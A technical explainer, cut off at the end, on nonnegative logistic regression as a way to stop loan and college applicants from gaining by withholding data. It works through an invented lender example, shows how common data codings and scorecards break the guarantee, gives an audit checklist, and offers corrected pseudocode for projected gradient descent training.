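# Logistic regression with nonnegative weights as a defence against withheld features

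## Why applicants withhold data and what a classifier can do about it

Lenders, colleges and immigration offices often run an applicant's data through a classifier, a rule that assigns one of two labels, such as "approve" or "reject". An applicant who knows the rule can sometimes get a better result by withholding some data. Nonnegative logistic regression is a classifier that removes this incentive. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as incentive-compatible logistic regression, or IC-LR.

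The motivating case comes from American college admissions. Most US colleges at the time required a score from at least one of two tests, the SAT and the ACT, and close to two million people took each of them in 2016. Many applicants now take both and choose which scores to send. A college that receives only an ACT score cannot tell whether the applicant did badly on the SAT and withheld that score or never took the test, perhaps because her school required the ACT or the SAT dates clashed with something else.

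In a small example from the paper, SAT and ACT scores are each either high or low, and the college knows from past records which combinations go with students it ought to admit. Ideally it would admit anyone with two high scores, anyone with a high SAT and a low ACT, and anyone whose only score is high. It would reject anyone with a low SAT and a high ACT. But those applicants can withhold the SAT and look the same as people who took only the ACT and did well, so the college has to admit both groups or reject both. With the probabilities in the example, rejecting both produces fewer errors, so people who really did take only the ACT and did well lose places they would have had if nobody withheld scores.

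Real applicants do withhold data strategically. In *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023) studied applications to 50 major US colleges for entry in fall 2021, when many colleges had made test scores optional because of the pandemic. Applicants withheld low scores and sent high ones, and their choices also varied with how hard it had been for their local peers to find a test. Higher Ed Dive reported that students who had taken the SAT but lived in areas with long shutdowns withheld their scores more often than students in areas that reopened quickly. The researchers guessed that students in the areas with long shutdowns expected colleges to assume they had never had the chance to take a test.

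Many applicants who submit only one score have no other score to withhold, though. In North Carolina every student takes the ACT, and Shah (2026) found in *College Admissions Testing and Learning about Ability* that low-income students are less likely than their peers to take the SAT as well. A college that assumed every applicant with only an ACT score was hiding an SAT score would misjudge low-income students more often than others.

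### The withholding model

Krishnaswamy and colleagues make a few simplifying assumptions. Each person has a list of features, some of which may be missing. A feature is naturally missing when the person does not have it, for example because she never took the SAT. Withholding means leaving out a true value at prediction time, when the decision-maker applies the trained classifier to new people. An applicant may withhold any subset of her features but may not alter the ones she reports. Someone with an SAT score of 1250 and an ACT score of 28 can report both, either one alone, or neither. The decision-maker trains the classifier on historical data in which no one withheld features.

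Every applicant wants the same outcome, the positive label, coded 1. Every applicant also knows the classifier, and so sends whichever permitted report gets the best result. Game theorists call that report her best response. Write $x \to x'$ when $x'$ is what remains of $x$ after dropping some features, or none. The error rate of a classifier $f$ is then the share of people whose true label $y$ differs from the best label within their reach:

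$$\ell(f)=\Pr\left[\,y \neq \max_{x'\,:\,x\to x'} f(x')\,\right]$$

The assumption that applicants know the classifier is often realistic. Some institutions, such as the Indian Institutes of Technology and the Canadian immigration service, publish their criteria, and elsewhere applicants can learn what works from repeated decisions. Secrecy is also a poor defence. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that secrecy can leave the decision-maker worse off than full disclosure when decisions are repeated and people who cannot see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of earlier ones.

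If every applicant had taken both tests, a college could reject all incomplete applications. Nobody would gain by leaving a score out, and the college could use whatever formula predicted best. But if some good applicants have gaps they cannot fill, this policy rejects them along with the withholders.

The model also leaves out lying, such as reporting 1500 in place of a true 1100. A classifier that only makes omission unprofitable doesn't prevent this, since a false value may score higher than the true one. The decision-maker needs some way to check what applicants report. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits, which attach a chance of detection and a penalty to each item that people can fake. In its example, an applicant just short of acceptance can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of her assets at a cost of 0.2,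 with a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so she earns the credential.

Withholding and faking both belong to strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to them. Hardt and colleagues gave the field its standard form, a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" may then spend effort or money to change his input. Their opening example is the number of books in a household, which predicts a child's success at school until parents learn that it counts and add books that nobody reads. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, sorts the literature by how researchers treat these responses. Researchers on robustness assume that every response is gaming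 and look for classifiers that stay accurate anyway. Those on fairness study the effects on society, and those on improvement and causality allow that some responses, such as paying off a debt, change the person's true label. The 2021 method belongs with robustness, since hiding a late payment does not make an applicant more likely to repay. It is simpler than most related methods because it assumes that applicants can drop a feature without effort or expense but cannot alter one, whereas Hardt and colleagues had to model what each change would require of the person making it.

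People may also have reason to misreport when all they want is an accurate prediction, for instance of the right dose of a drug or the songs they will like. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler attribute this to variable selection, the common practice of discarding weak predictors while fitting a model. In *The Model Selection Curse* (2018), they consider a single yes-or-no characteristic. A person's report affects the prediction only if the procedure keeps that characteristic. When the noise in the sample is lopsided, the estimated effect in those cases can be so biased that a false report makes the prediction more accurate. When the noise is symmetric, honesty is best. In *On incentive-compatible estimators* (2022), they show that symmetric noise no longer guarantees this when there are several characteristics. Suppose three characteristics shift a patient's ideal dose by about +1,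 −1 and −1, each is present in half of an evenly spread sample, and the procedure keeps only the first. The model's constant term then includes the average combined effect of the two discarded characteristics, which is −1. A patient with none of the three gets a dose one unit too low, which she can correct by falsely claiming the first characteristic.

The 2022 paper also covers a web user who can delete cookies but cannot forge them, which counts as withholding here. If she expects every cookie to have the same nonzero average effect, deleting cookies can benefit her only if she starts with few. A classifier whose score never rises when data is omitted would not solve her problem, because she is not trying to get a high score.

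### Logistic regression and a loan example

Krishnaswamy and colleagues built their method on logistic regression, a popular choice in credit approval. The method gives each feature a number called a weight, multiplies the feature's value $x_i$ by its weight $\beta_i$, and adds the products to a constant $\beta_0$, the intercept. The total is the applicant's score:

$$s=\beta_0+\sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

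Increasing a feature's value raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The logistic function, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score into an estimated probability of the positive label (label 1). A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 to about 0.88 and a score of −2 to about 0.12. The classifier assigns label 1 when the probability is at least 0.5, or equivalently when the score is at least 0. Training means choosing the intercept and weights that best fit past cases with known labels. The formula needs a value for every feature, and the simplest convention is to code a missing value as 0, so that the feature adds nothing to the score.

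An invented lender has 1,000 applicants, and "approve" is the correct label for those who would repay. Of these applicants, 400 have a payment record with no late payments, and 360 of them would repay. Another 400 have late payments, and 120 of them would repay. The remaining 200 have no payment record, perhaps because they have never borrowed, and 120 of them would repay. The lender uses a single feature, "has late payments", coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no or for a missing value.

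Suppose first that every applicant reports the feature. The 600 applicants with an input of 0 include 480 who would repay (80%), and the 400 with an input of 1 include 120 (30%). With a single two-valued feature, ordinary logistic regression reproduces these rates, here with an intercept of 1.4 and a weight of −2.2 (to one decimal place). Applicants with an input of 0 score 1.4 and get the loan, while those with an input of 1 score −0.8 and are rejected. The lender is right about 480 of the people it approves and 280 of those it rejects, so its accuracy is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%.

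Now the lender publishes the formula. An applicant with late payments can raise their score from −0.8 to 1.4 by leaving the field blank, and all 400 such applicants do so.

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Input and decision if all report | Input and decision after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 400 | 360 | 0, approve | 0, approve |
| Late payments | 400 | 120 | 1, reject | 0 (blank), approve |
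| No payment record | 200 | 120 | 0 (blank), approve | 0 (blank), approve |
| Correct decisions | | | 760 (76%) | 600 (60%) |

The lender now approves everyone, and its accuracy falls to 60%, the share of applicants who would repay. Loans to people who will not repay rise from 120 to 400. Retraining on the new applications would not help, since all 1,000 have the same input.

### Truthful classifiers

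A classifier is truthful if no applicant can get a better label by dropping features, that is, if $f(x)\ge f(x')$ whenever $x\to x'$. Reporting everything is then always a best choice, though not necessarily the only one. The lender's ordinary model is not truthful, because it rejects a person who reports late payments and approves the same person if the field is blank. Krishnaswamy and colleagues note that truthful methods also work when applicants don't know the exact formula. Applicants indeed don't have to work out which features to report, but they do have to believe that the classifier is truthful. Someone who wrongly thinks that a blank looks better could withhold a feature and lose a loan she would otherwise have received.

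The decision-maker loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. For any classifier $f$, let $f'$ give each person the best label she could have reached under $f$ by dropping features. Everyone ends up with the same label as under $f$. The new classifier is truthful because dropping features is transitive. If one report can be reduced to a second and the second to a third, the first can be reduced directly to the third, so a person with more data has every option open to someone with only part of it. This is a case of what economists call the revelation principle, which can fail when the permitted changes to a report are not transitive.

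The truthful equivalent of the lender's published model is the rule "approve everyone", which is 60% accurate. Another truthful rule would approve only people who report a record without late payments. Nobody could gain by leaving the record blank under that rule, but it would turn away the 120 people who have no record and would repay. Nonnegative logistic regression is truthful by construction because it codes missing values as 0 and requires inputs and feature weights to be at least zero, so leaving a feature out can never raise the score. The lender's model doesn't meet the requirement on weights because it has a weight of −2.2.

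## Coding the inputs so that withholding never pays

To see why withholding never pays under nonnegative logistic regression, suppose an applicant with features $x$ leaves out some set $D$ of them and reports $x'$. Each omitted input becomes 0 and the rest of her score stays the same, so

$$s(x)-s(x')=\sum_{i\in D}\beta_i x_i\ \ge\ 0$$

Each feature adds its weight times its value to an applicant's score. Neither factor is negative, so hiding features can only lower her score or leave it unchanged. If her steady job contributes 0.9 and her savings 0.4, hiding both lowers her score by 1.3. Hiding features therefore can't turn a rejection into an approval as long as everyone faces the same threshold. This holds however many features she hides and however the lender trained the model. She may still be indifferent about revealing some features, because hiding one with a weight of zero doesn't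 change her score.

Conversely, if $\beta_i$ is negative, anyone with a positive value of feature $i$ raises her score by $|\beta_i|x_i$ when she leaves it out. Her label flips if her score crosses the threshold, that is, if $-|\beta_i|x_i \le s(x) < 0$. The late payers in the loan example score −0.8 and gain 2.2, so all of their labels flip.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe nonnegative weights as equivalent to requiring that dropping a feature never improves the label. A negative weight does no harm, however, if nobody is close enough to the threshold for it to change their label. With an intercept of 5 and a single 0/1 feature whose weight is −1, everyone scores 4 or 5 and gets the loan whatever they report. Relying on this exception would be unwise because the incentive to withhold returns as soon as the lender raises its threshold or sets interest rates by score.

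### The condition for any additive score

Many credit scorecards award points for ranges of values instead of multiplying a value by a weight. The score is still a sum, $s(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, where $g_i(v)$ stands for the points that go with reporting the value $v$ and $g_i(*)$ for the points that go with a blank. Withholding never raises the score if, for every feature that applicants can withhold,

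$$g_i(*)\le g_i(v)\quad\text{for every value } v \text{ that someone could report}$$

This condition means that a missing value must add no more to the score than the worst reported value. The proof is the one above with $g_i(v)-g_i(*)$ in place of $\beta_i x_i$. The condition is also necessary, because anyone whose true value adds less than a blank can raise their score by leaving it out.

The documentation of MathWorks' *formatpoints*, a function for scaling credit scorecards, includes an example that violates the condition even though every entry in the points table is positive. Customers under 33 get 54.06 points for their age, those aged 33 to 36 get 56.28 and those aged 37 to 39 get 60.01, but a missing age gets 64.98. Tenants get 62.14 points for their residential status, while a blank gets 74.13. A 30-year-old tenant can therefore gain 22.9 points by leaving out both. In this scorecard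 50 points double the odds that a customer is a good risk, so the two blanks improve the tenant's apparent odds by about 37%. The points for blanks are based on the outcomes of 30 customers with no recorded age and 40 with no recorded residential status in the training data. These estimates are sensible for people whose data is naturally missing, but not once other applicants know the table and can leave fields blank to gain points.

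The software also has a setting called "MinPoints", which meets the condition exactly by giving a blank the lowest number of points available for that field. Another setting, "ZeroWOE", gives a blank a neutral value, so anyone with a worse-than-neutral value gains by leaving the field empty. Even when "MinPoints" is on, an auditor should check the table, because the setting doesn't affect fields that already have their own row for missing data. In the example, a missing age gets 64.98 points whether the setting is on or off.

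An additive score that meets the condition can be rewritten as a nonnegative model. The conversion replaces each feature with $z_i=g_i(x_i)-g_i(*)$ if the applicant reports it and with 0 if it is missing, gives every $z_i$ a weight of 1, and moves the points for blanks into the intercept. The scores don't change, and all the inputs and weights are now at least zero. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows more broadly that, for attackers who modify a program to escape detection, every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotonic one with suitable processing of the features.

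A monotonic classifier can still fail the condition on blanks. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines monotonicity for one chosen feature at a time. If two inputs differ only in that feature, the input with the higher value must score at least as high. In the paper's example of a detector for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, a site that runs more background threads must never look less suspicious. This definition compares only reported values, so it doesn't restrict how a blank is scored. In the MathWorks scorecard, points rise steadily with age, so the score is monotonic in age, but customers under 40 gain by leaving their age out.

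A score can also be safe against withholding without being monotonic. A lender might give 0.2 points for having no credit cards, 1.0 for one to three cards and 0.5 for four or more. If a blank earns 0, nobody gains by leaving the field empty. Someone with four cards would score higher by reporting three, but the withholding model assumes that people can't alter values. In nonnegative logistic regression, monotonicity and safety coincide, because a weight of at least zero makes the score monotonic and ensures that no reported value scores below a blank.

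The worst value in the condition is the worst that anyone could report, which may be lower than the worst reported so far. *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets* (2026) proposes a scheme in which job candidates can share a questionnaire with university departments. A candidate who doesn't share it gets the lowest score among those who did. The paper shows that sharing maximises her expected utility, because her own score is at least as likely to reach any given level as the lowest score is. But a candidate who already knew that her score was below all the others would do better not to share it. Applicants who know a lender's formula can work out their scores, so the lender should base the points for a blank on the lowest possible value.

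Some decision-makers don't want to remove the incentive to withhold. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, model a college that assigns a test score to applicants who send none. A student submits her score only if it is higher than the one the college would assign, so the college can get everyone to submit by assigning a low enough score. Many colleges instead promise that withholding won't put anyone at a disadvantage. The economists suggest this may mean that the college assigns the score it would expect from the rest of the application. Students who did worse than expected then gain by withholding. A college under public pressure may prefer to let students gain this way. If it wants to admit fencers with weak scores, it can assign fencers a very high score, so that none of them submits and outsiders can't tell which ones have weak scores.

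### Features that nobody can withhold

A mandatory feature's weight can have either sign, because the feature adds the same amount to the score whatever else the applicant withholds. Krishnaswamy and colleagues constrain every feature weight because applicants in their model can drop any feature. A lender, however, always knows the loan amount an applicant requests. It can give that amount a weight of −0.1 per thousand dollars, which lowers the score by 2.0 for a $20,000 loan, and the applicant can't avoid the deduction by withholding the amount.

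The same goes for data that the lender gets from someone other than the applicant. If the invented lender could obtain every existing payment record from a credit bureau, a blank would always mean there was no record. The lender could then keep its ordinary model and its accuracy of 76%.

A field is mandatory only if the software can't produce a score without it. Marking the field with an asterisk on the form doesn't guarantee this. In the MathWorks example, an age of −100 earns the 64.98 points for a missing age, and the entry "House", which isn't one of the residence categories, earns the same 74.13 points as a blank. Someone required to fill in a field could therefore enter nonsense and get the same benefit as leaving it empty.

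The intercept needs no constraint either, and it must be free to go below zero. If the intercept, inputs and feature weights were all nonnegative, no score could be negative and the lender would approve everyone. Krishnaswamy and colleagues' published training algorithm sets a negative intercept to zero, so anyone who implements it with nonnegative inputs should leave the intercept out of that step.

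### Codings that break the guarantee

Most of the errors that can break the guarantee are in the code that prepares the data, so a reviewer who checks only the weights will miss them.

Standardising, a common way to code a feature, subtracts the feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, which makes every below-average value negative. Suppose a test has an average of 1000, a standard deviation of 200 and a weight of 0.5 on the standardised score. An applicant who scored 800 has an input of −1 and a contribution of −0.5. If the software codes a blank as 0, she gains 0.5 by leaving the field blank.

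It is unclear how Krishnaswamy and colleagues dealt with this in their experiments. In their supplement, they say that they converted categories into 0/1 inputs and then standardised the features to help training converge. They mention in a footnote that negative inputs can be shifted upwards, but they don't say in the supplement whether they did this after standardising or how they coded missing values for IC-LR. The accuracy figures don't show what they did either, because Krishnaswamy and colleagues assumed that applicants would report everything to IC-LR.

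Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average is safe, since zero stays zero. Shifting is also safe if the software sets blanks to 0 after the shift. For example, adding 5 to a feature that runs from −5 to 5 produces inputs from 0 to 10. But if the software coded blanks as 0 before the shift, they become 5, and everyone in the lower half of the range gains by withholding.

Mean imputation, which fills a blank with the training average, causes the same trouble even without standardising. Suppose income in thousands of dollars has a weight of 0.05 and an average of 40. A person with an income of 20 adds 1.0 to her score if she reports it and 2.0 if she doesn't. The damage depends on whether the filled-in values help applicants. Krishnaswamy and colleagues found that in one test on Australian credit data these values mostly hurt applicants, which left little reason to withhold.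 Predicting the missing value from the applicant's other answers is no safer, and it adds another problem because dropping one answer can change the value that the software fills in for another.

A missing-value flag is an extra input that equals 1 when a field is blank. If a reported value contributes 0.6 and the flag has a weight of 1.0, the applicant gains 0.4 by leaving the field empty. A flag with a negative weight is harmless when all the other weights are nonnegative, because a blank then adds less to the score than any reported value. In an ordinary model, even a negative weight on the flag may not be low enough to deter withholding.

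Half of the invented lender's 800 applicants with a payment record have late payments, so mean imputation fills a blank with 0.5. With a flag instead, ordinary logistic regression can reproduce the repayment rates of all three groups (90%, 30% and 60%), using an intercept of 2.2, a weight of −3.0 on late payments and a weight of −1.8 on the flag.

| How the lender codes a blank | Score with no late payment | Score with late payments | Score with a blank |
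|---|---|---|---|
| As 0 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| As the average, 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| As 0, with a flag | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Under both mean imputation and the flag, a blank is scored worse than a clean record but better than late payments. All 400 late payers therefore leave the field empty, and accuracy falls to 60% again under either coding. The lender still can't remove the incentive and reject late payers without also rejecting everyone who has no record.

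Filling in missing values with the median and adding flags to mark them are both routine. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a research model of past admissions decisions with 427 ordinary inputs and 420 missing-value flags. Missing numbers take the median, and missing yes/no answers count as "false". This coding doesn't affect applicants' incentives in a study of past decisions, but a college that used it in a published admissions formula could end up rewarding applicants for leaving answers blank.

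Averages over reported items are unsafe because leaving an item out changes the number of items. Grades of 90, 80 and 40 average 70, and dropping the 40 raises the average to 85. Dividing the total by a fixed three gives 70 with all the grades and 56.7 without the 40. Ratios can also fail. Someone with $10,000 in savings and debts of $5,000 and $15,000 has a savings-to-debt ratio of 0.5, but reporting only the smaller debt raises it to 2. A sum of nonnegative items is safe, and so is the highest item reported, such as the better of two test scores. The lowest item reported is unsafe because an applicant can raise it by leaving out the lowest one.

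Some lenders might set a lower threshold for incomplete applications to avoid penalising people who lack data. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 for a complete application and 1.5 for an incomplete one. An applicant with a score of 2.5 misses the first threshold, but if she drops a feature that contributes 0.5, she scores 2.0 and passes. Thresholds can differ safely only if dropping a feature never lowers the applicant's threshold. Reduced-feature modelling, which trains a separate model for each combination of available features, has a similar weakness, because an applicant can choose her model by choosing what to report. Krishnaswamy and colleagues found that it accepted too many people as a result.

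It is easy to overlook that a feature such as a bank balance can fall below its assumed minimum of zero. With a weight of 0.001 per dollar, a balance of −$300 contributes −0.3 and a blank contributes 0, so an overdrawn applicant scores higher by withholding the balance. The same problem arises if the lender shifts a feature by the lowest value in its training data and a new applicant has a lower one. Setting any negative transformed value to zero before scoring fixes this, but the model then scores an overdraft the same as a blank.

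### Products of features

Some features matter mainly in combination, and a model can capture this with a product such as $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$. Products are safe when their weights are nonnegative and they become zero if any factor is missing, because dropping a feature then removes a contribution that was at least zero. Coding blanks as 0 before multiplying makes the product zero. Some code instead replaces a missing factor with 1 so that it has no effect on the product. If $x_1$ is 4 and $x_2$ is 0.5, their product is 2, but an applicant who leaves out $x_2$ raises it to 4.

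The exemption for mandatory features doesn't cover their products with features that applicants can withhold. Suppose savings have a weight of 1.0, and the product of savings and the length of the loan in years has a weight of −0.1. Each unit of savings is then worth 1.0 minus 0.1 for every year of the loan. That is 0.5 on a five-year loan but −0.5 on a 15-year loan, where the applicant does better to hide her savings.

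### Auditing a scoring pipeline

A reviewer can follow the data from the raw form to the decision:

1. List every field and mark the ones that an applicant can leave out. Include fields that accept "prefer not to say" or an invalid entry.
2. Submit a blank in each of these fields and look at the number that reaches the model after all filling, shifting and scaling. In nonnegative logistic regression it should be 0.
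3. Find the lowest value that anyone could report in each field, from the definition of the field and not from the training data. Check that it is still at least 0 after the same steps.
4. Check that every weight on a withholdable feature is at least zero, including the weights on products. The intercept and the weights on mandatory features can have any sign.
5. If the model is a scorecard, compare the points for a blank with the lowest points in the same field's table.
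6. Look for inputs that the software computes from several answers, such as averages, ratios, minimums and counts of missing fields. Remove one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up.
7. Check that incomplete applications don't face a lower threshold, a separate model or a more lenient manual review.
8. Run some real applications through the whole pipeline, delete one withholdable answer at a time, and then delete further answers from the shortened applications. Any deletion that raises the score or improves the decision points to an error in an earlier step.

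## Training the model with projected gradient descent

Any nonnegative weights, even all zeros, remove the incentive to withhold features. Training aims to find the nonnegative weights that predict best. Krishnaswamy and colleagues do this with projected gradient descent. Each round moves the weights a little in the direction that improves the fit, then resets any negative weight to zero.

### The log loss and its gradient

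Logistic regression measures fit with the log loss. If $p_j$ is the model's estimated probability for applicant $j$ and $y_j$ is her true label, the average loss over $n$ applicants is

$$L(\beta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[y_j\ln p_j+(1-y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\Big]$$

An applicant who repays adds 0.22 to the sum if her estimated probability was 0.8, but 2.30 if it was 0.1.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Koike and Tanoue (2017), in *Oracle inequalities for sign constrained generalized linear models*, give the derivatives of one applicant's loss with respect to her score. The first derivative is $p_j-y_j$, the prediction minus the label, and the second is $p_j(1-p_j)$. A weight affects the score in proportion to its input, so the gradients for the intercept and for feature $i$ are

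$$g_0=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j-y_j),\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j-y_j)\,x_{ji}$$

An applicant with a blank has an input of 0 and adds nothing to that feature's gradient.

The second derivative is always positive, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. The second derivative also never exceeds 1/4, and this bound determines how large a step is safe.

### The gradient step and the projection

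With a step size $\eta$, one round of training is

$$\beta_0\leftarrow\beta_0-\eta g_0,\qquad \beta_i\leftarrow\max(\beta_i-\eta g_i,\,0)$$

Setting negative weights to zero is the Euclidean projection onto the nonnegative region, which means it gives the closest permitted point. Suppose a gradient step produces the weights 0.7 and −0.3. The squared distance from these to another pair of weights $(b_1,b_2)$ is $(b_1-0.7)^2+(b_2+0.3)^2$. Each term involves only one weight, so the two can be chosen separately. The best $b_1$ is 0.7, and the nonnegative $b_2$ closest to −0.3 is 0. The same argument works for any number of weights. It would fail if the permitted values of one weight depended on the others, for instance if the weights had to sum to 1.

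The nonnegative region is convex too, since the average of two sets of nonnegative weights is also nonnegative. For a convex loss and a convex region, projected gradient descent converges to the best permitted weights if the step size is small enough. A safe choice is

$$\eta\le\frac{4}{\text{average over applicants of }\big(1+\sum_i x_{ji}^2\big)}$$

With a small enough step size, every step lowers the loss unless the weights are already optimal. If some nonnegative weights separate the two labels perfectly, scaling them up always lowers the loss a little more, so no optimum exists and the weights grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

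### Training on the loan example

The invented lender starts with the intercept and the "late payments" weight both at zero, so all 1,000 applicants have an estimated repayment probability of 0.5. The model predicts 500 repayments, but 600 applicants would repay, so the intercept gradient is (500 − 600)/1,000 = −0.10. Among the 400 late payers, it predicts 200 repayments, but only 120 would repay, so the "late payments" gradient is (200 − 120)/1,000 = 0.08.

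With a step size of 1, the intercept rises to 0.10. The weight would fall to −0.08, but the projection resets it to 0. The same thing happens in every later round.

| Steps taken | Intercept | Estimated probability for everyone | Intercept gradient | "Late payments" gradient | "Late payments" weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.100 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.525 | −0.075 | 0.090 | 0 |
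| 2 | 0.175 | 0.544 | −0.056 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.558 | −0.042 | 0.103 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.405 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.120 | 0 |

The intercept converges to ln 1.5 = 0.405, where the estimated probability equals the overall repayment rate of 60%. It comes within 0.001 of this value after 22 steps. By the formula above, the step size here can be as large as 4/1.4 = 2.86. With a step size of 2.8, the intercept gets equally close in six steps.

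The lender approves everyone because the model's only feature has a weight of zero. Fitting the model the ordinary way and then setting its weight of −2.2 to zero would be even worse, because the intercept would stay at 1.4 and the model would predict that 80% of applicants repay.

### How to recognise the optimum

At the constrained optimum, the gradients meet these conditions:

- The intercept gradient is zero.
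- The gradient of every positive weight is zero.
- The gradient of every zero weight is zero or positive.

A positive weight can move in either direction, so the loss can still be reduced unless the weight's gradient is zero. A weight of zero can only increase, so it should stay at zero if its gradient is positive, because increasing it would raise the loss. In the loan example, the final gradient for "late payments" is 0.12 because the model predicts that 240 late payers will repay when only 120 would. A negative weight would improve the fit, but the constraint forbids it.

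These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for any permitted weights $\beta$ and any weights $\beta^*$ that pass the test,

$$L(\beta)\ \ge\ L(\beta^*)+\sum_{i:\,\beta_i^*=0} g_i\,\beta_i\ \ge\ L(\beta^*)$$

The terms for the intercept and the positive weights are zero because their gradients are zero, and each remaining term is a product of nonnegative numbers. The test therefore works on weights from any training method, and a reviewer needs only the training data and the weights to run it.

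A weight at zero during training may still become positive later. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have the positive label, and that a 0/1 feature is present in 500 people, of whom 75 have the label. The feature is favourable, since only 25 of the 500 people without it have the label. But when training starts from zero, the model predicts 250 positive labels among the people with the feature, so the gradient for its weight is (250 − 75)/1,000 = 0.175. The first step makes the weight negative, and the projection returns it to zero. Once the intercept has fallen enough that the estimated probability for people with the feature is below 15%, the gradient turns negative and the weight starts to rise. It ends at about 1.21, with an intercept of −2.94. Code that permanently discards a feature the first time its weight reaches zero would wrongly discard this one. If the intercept instead starts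 at the log odds of the positive label, here ln(100/900) = −2.20, the weight rises from the first step.

### Errors in the published algorithm

The pseudocode in the 2021 paper clips the intercept, which makes the classifier accept everyone when the inputs are nonnegative.

On test data with equal numbers of both labels, a classifier that accepts everyone is right about half the time. Krishnaswamy and colleagues report accuracies of 78.8%, 65.4% and 63.9% on Australian, German and Polish credit data, using four features with a fifth of the values missing. These results can't have come from the printed algorithm if the inputs were nonnegative. The 49.9% they report for Taiwan could have come from it, but a correct version would score about the same if all its weights ended at zero.

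The researchers may also have left the standardised inputs unshifted, in which case a nonnegative intercept wouldn't have forced the model to accept everyone. On balanced data with centred features, the best intercept is often near zero, so clipping it may have made little difference. Clipping would matter much more for a lender that uses nonnegative inputs and approves a minority of its applicants.

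The stopping rule is wrong too. The algorithm defines $\Delta$ as the current loss minus the previous loss and continues while $\Delta$ is greater than a threshold of zero or more, so training would stop as soon as the loss fell. The sign is probably a slip. The paper's pseudocode for another classifier has the same formula, but according to the accompanying text, each round classifies at least one more example correctly, so $\Delta$ is at least one divided by the number of examples. That is true only if $\Delta$ is the previous loss minus the current one.

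Correcting the sign isn't enough, because this rule uses the share of wrong labels as its loss instead of the log loss, and that share can stay the same while the weights are still improving. In the example with 100 positive labels, a first step of size 1 lowers the intercept to −0.4, so the model rejects everyone and has an error rate of 10%. The second step doesn't change the error rate, and training stops with the useful feature's weight still at zero. Because everyone has the same score, a lender couldn't approve only the most promising applicants by lowering the threshold.

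The algorithm also sums the gradients instead of averaging them. This is valid, but the largest safe step size shrinks as the dataset grows. In the loan example, the summed gradients are −100 and 80, so a step size of 1 would move the intercept from 0 to 100.

The version below corrects these problems and adds an optional penalty:

```
Inputs:  x[j,i] >= 0, with blanks already coded as 0
         labels y[j], 0 or 1 (both present)
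         penalty lam >= 0, tolerance tol > 0

b0   = ln(number with label 1 / number with label 0)
b[i] = 0 for every feature i
eta  = 1 / (lam + average over j of (1 + sum_i x[j,i]^2) / 4)

repeat:
    p[j] = 1 / (1 + exp(-(b0 + sum_i b[i]*x[j,i])))   for every j
    g0   = average over j of (p[j] - y[j])
    g[i] = average over j of (p[j] - y[j])*x[j,i]
           + lam*b[i]                                for every i

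    if |g0| <= tol, and for every i either
           b[i] > 0 and |g[i]| <= tol, or
           b[i] = 0 and g[i] >= -tol:
        return b0, b

    b0   = b0 - eta*g0                 (no clipping)
    b[i] = max(b[i] - eta*g[i], 0)     for every i
```

On the loan data, this version returns the answer without taking a step, because the initial intercept is already ln 1.5. If the model includes mandatory features, the code should not apply the `max` to their weights. It should apply the same test to them as to the intercept, and keep `lam*b[i]` in their gradients.

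### Scaling and penalties

Features on very different scales make training slow. If applicants enter their income in dollars and the average squared income is 1.6 billion, the largest safe step size is about 0.0000000025. The weight of a 0/1 feature with a gradient of 0.1 would then take about four billion steps to rise by 1. Dividing income by 40,000 fixes this and leaves blanks at zero. To use the model with incomes in dollars, the lender divides the fitted income weight by 40,000.

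Centring is safe only if the blanks are already 0 when the software subtracts the average. A blank then becomes $-m$, where $m$ is the average, and a reported value becomes $x-m$. Reporting still adds $\beta x$ compared with a blank, since

$$\beta_0+\beta(x-m)=(\beta_0-\beta m)+\beta x$$

Centring in this order only changes the intercept, and it can speed up training.

The penalty in the pseudocode is a ridge penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\beta_i^2$ to the loss and shrinks large weights. A lasso penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and tends to set weak weights to exactly zero. Because no weight is negative here, the lasso penalty is just $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights, so the absolute value doesn't complicate training as it usually does. The only change to the gradient is that $\lambda$ is added to each $g_i$ instead of $\lambda\beta_i$. Neither penalty affects the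 guarantee. The penalty should exclude the intercept, since shrinking the intercept would pull the average prediction towards 50%. The lender can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data for several values of $\lambda$ and comparing the log loss on the rest.

### Software that accepts the constraint

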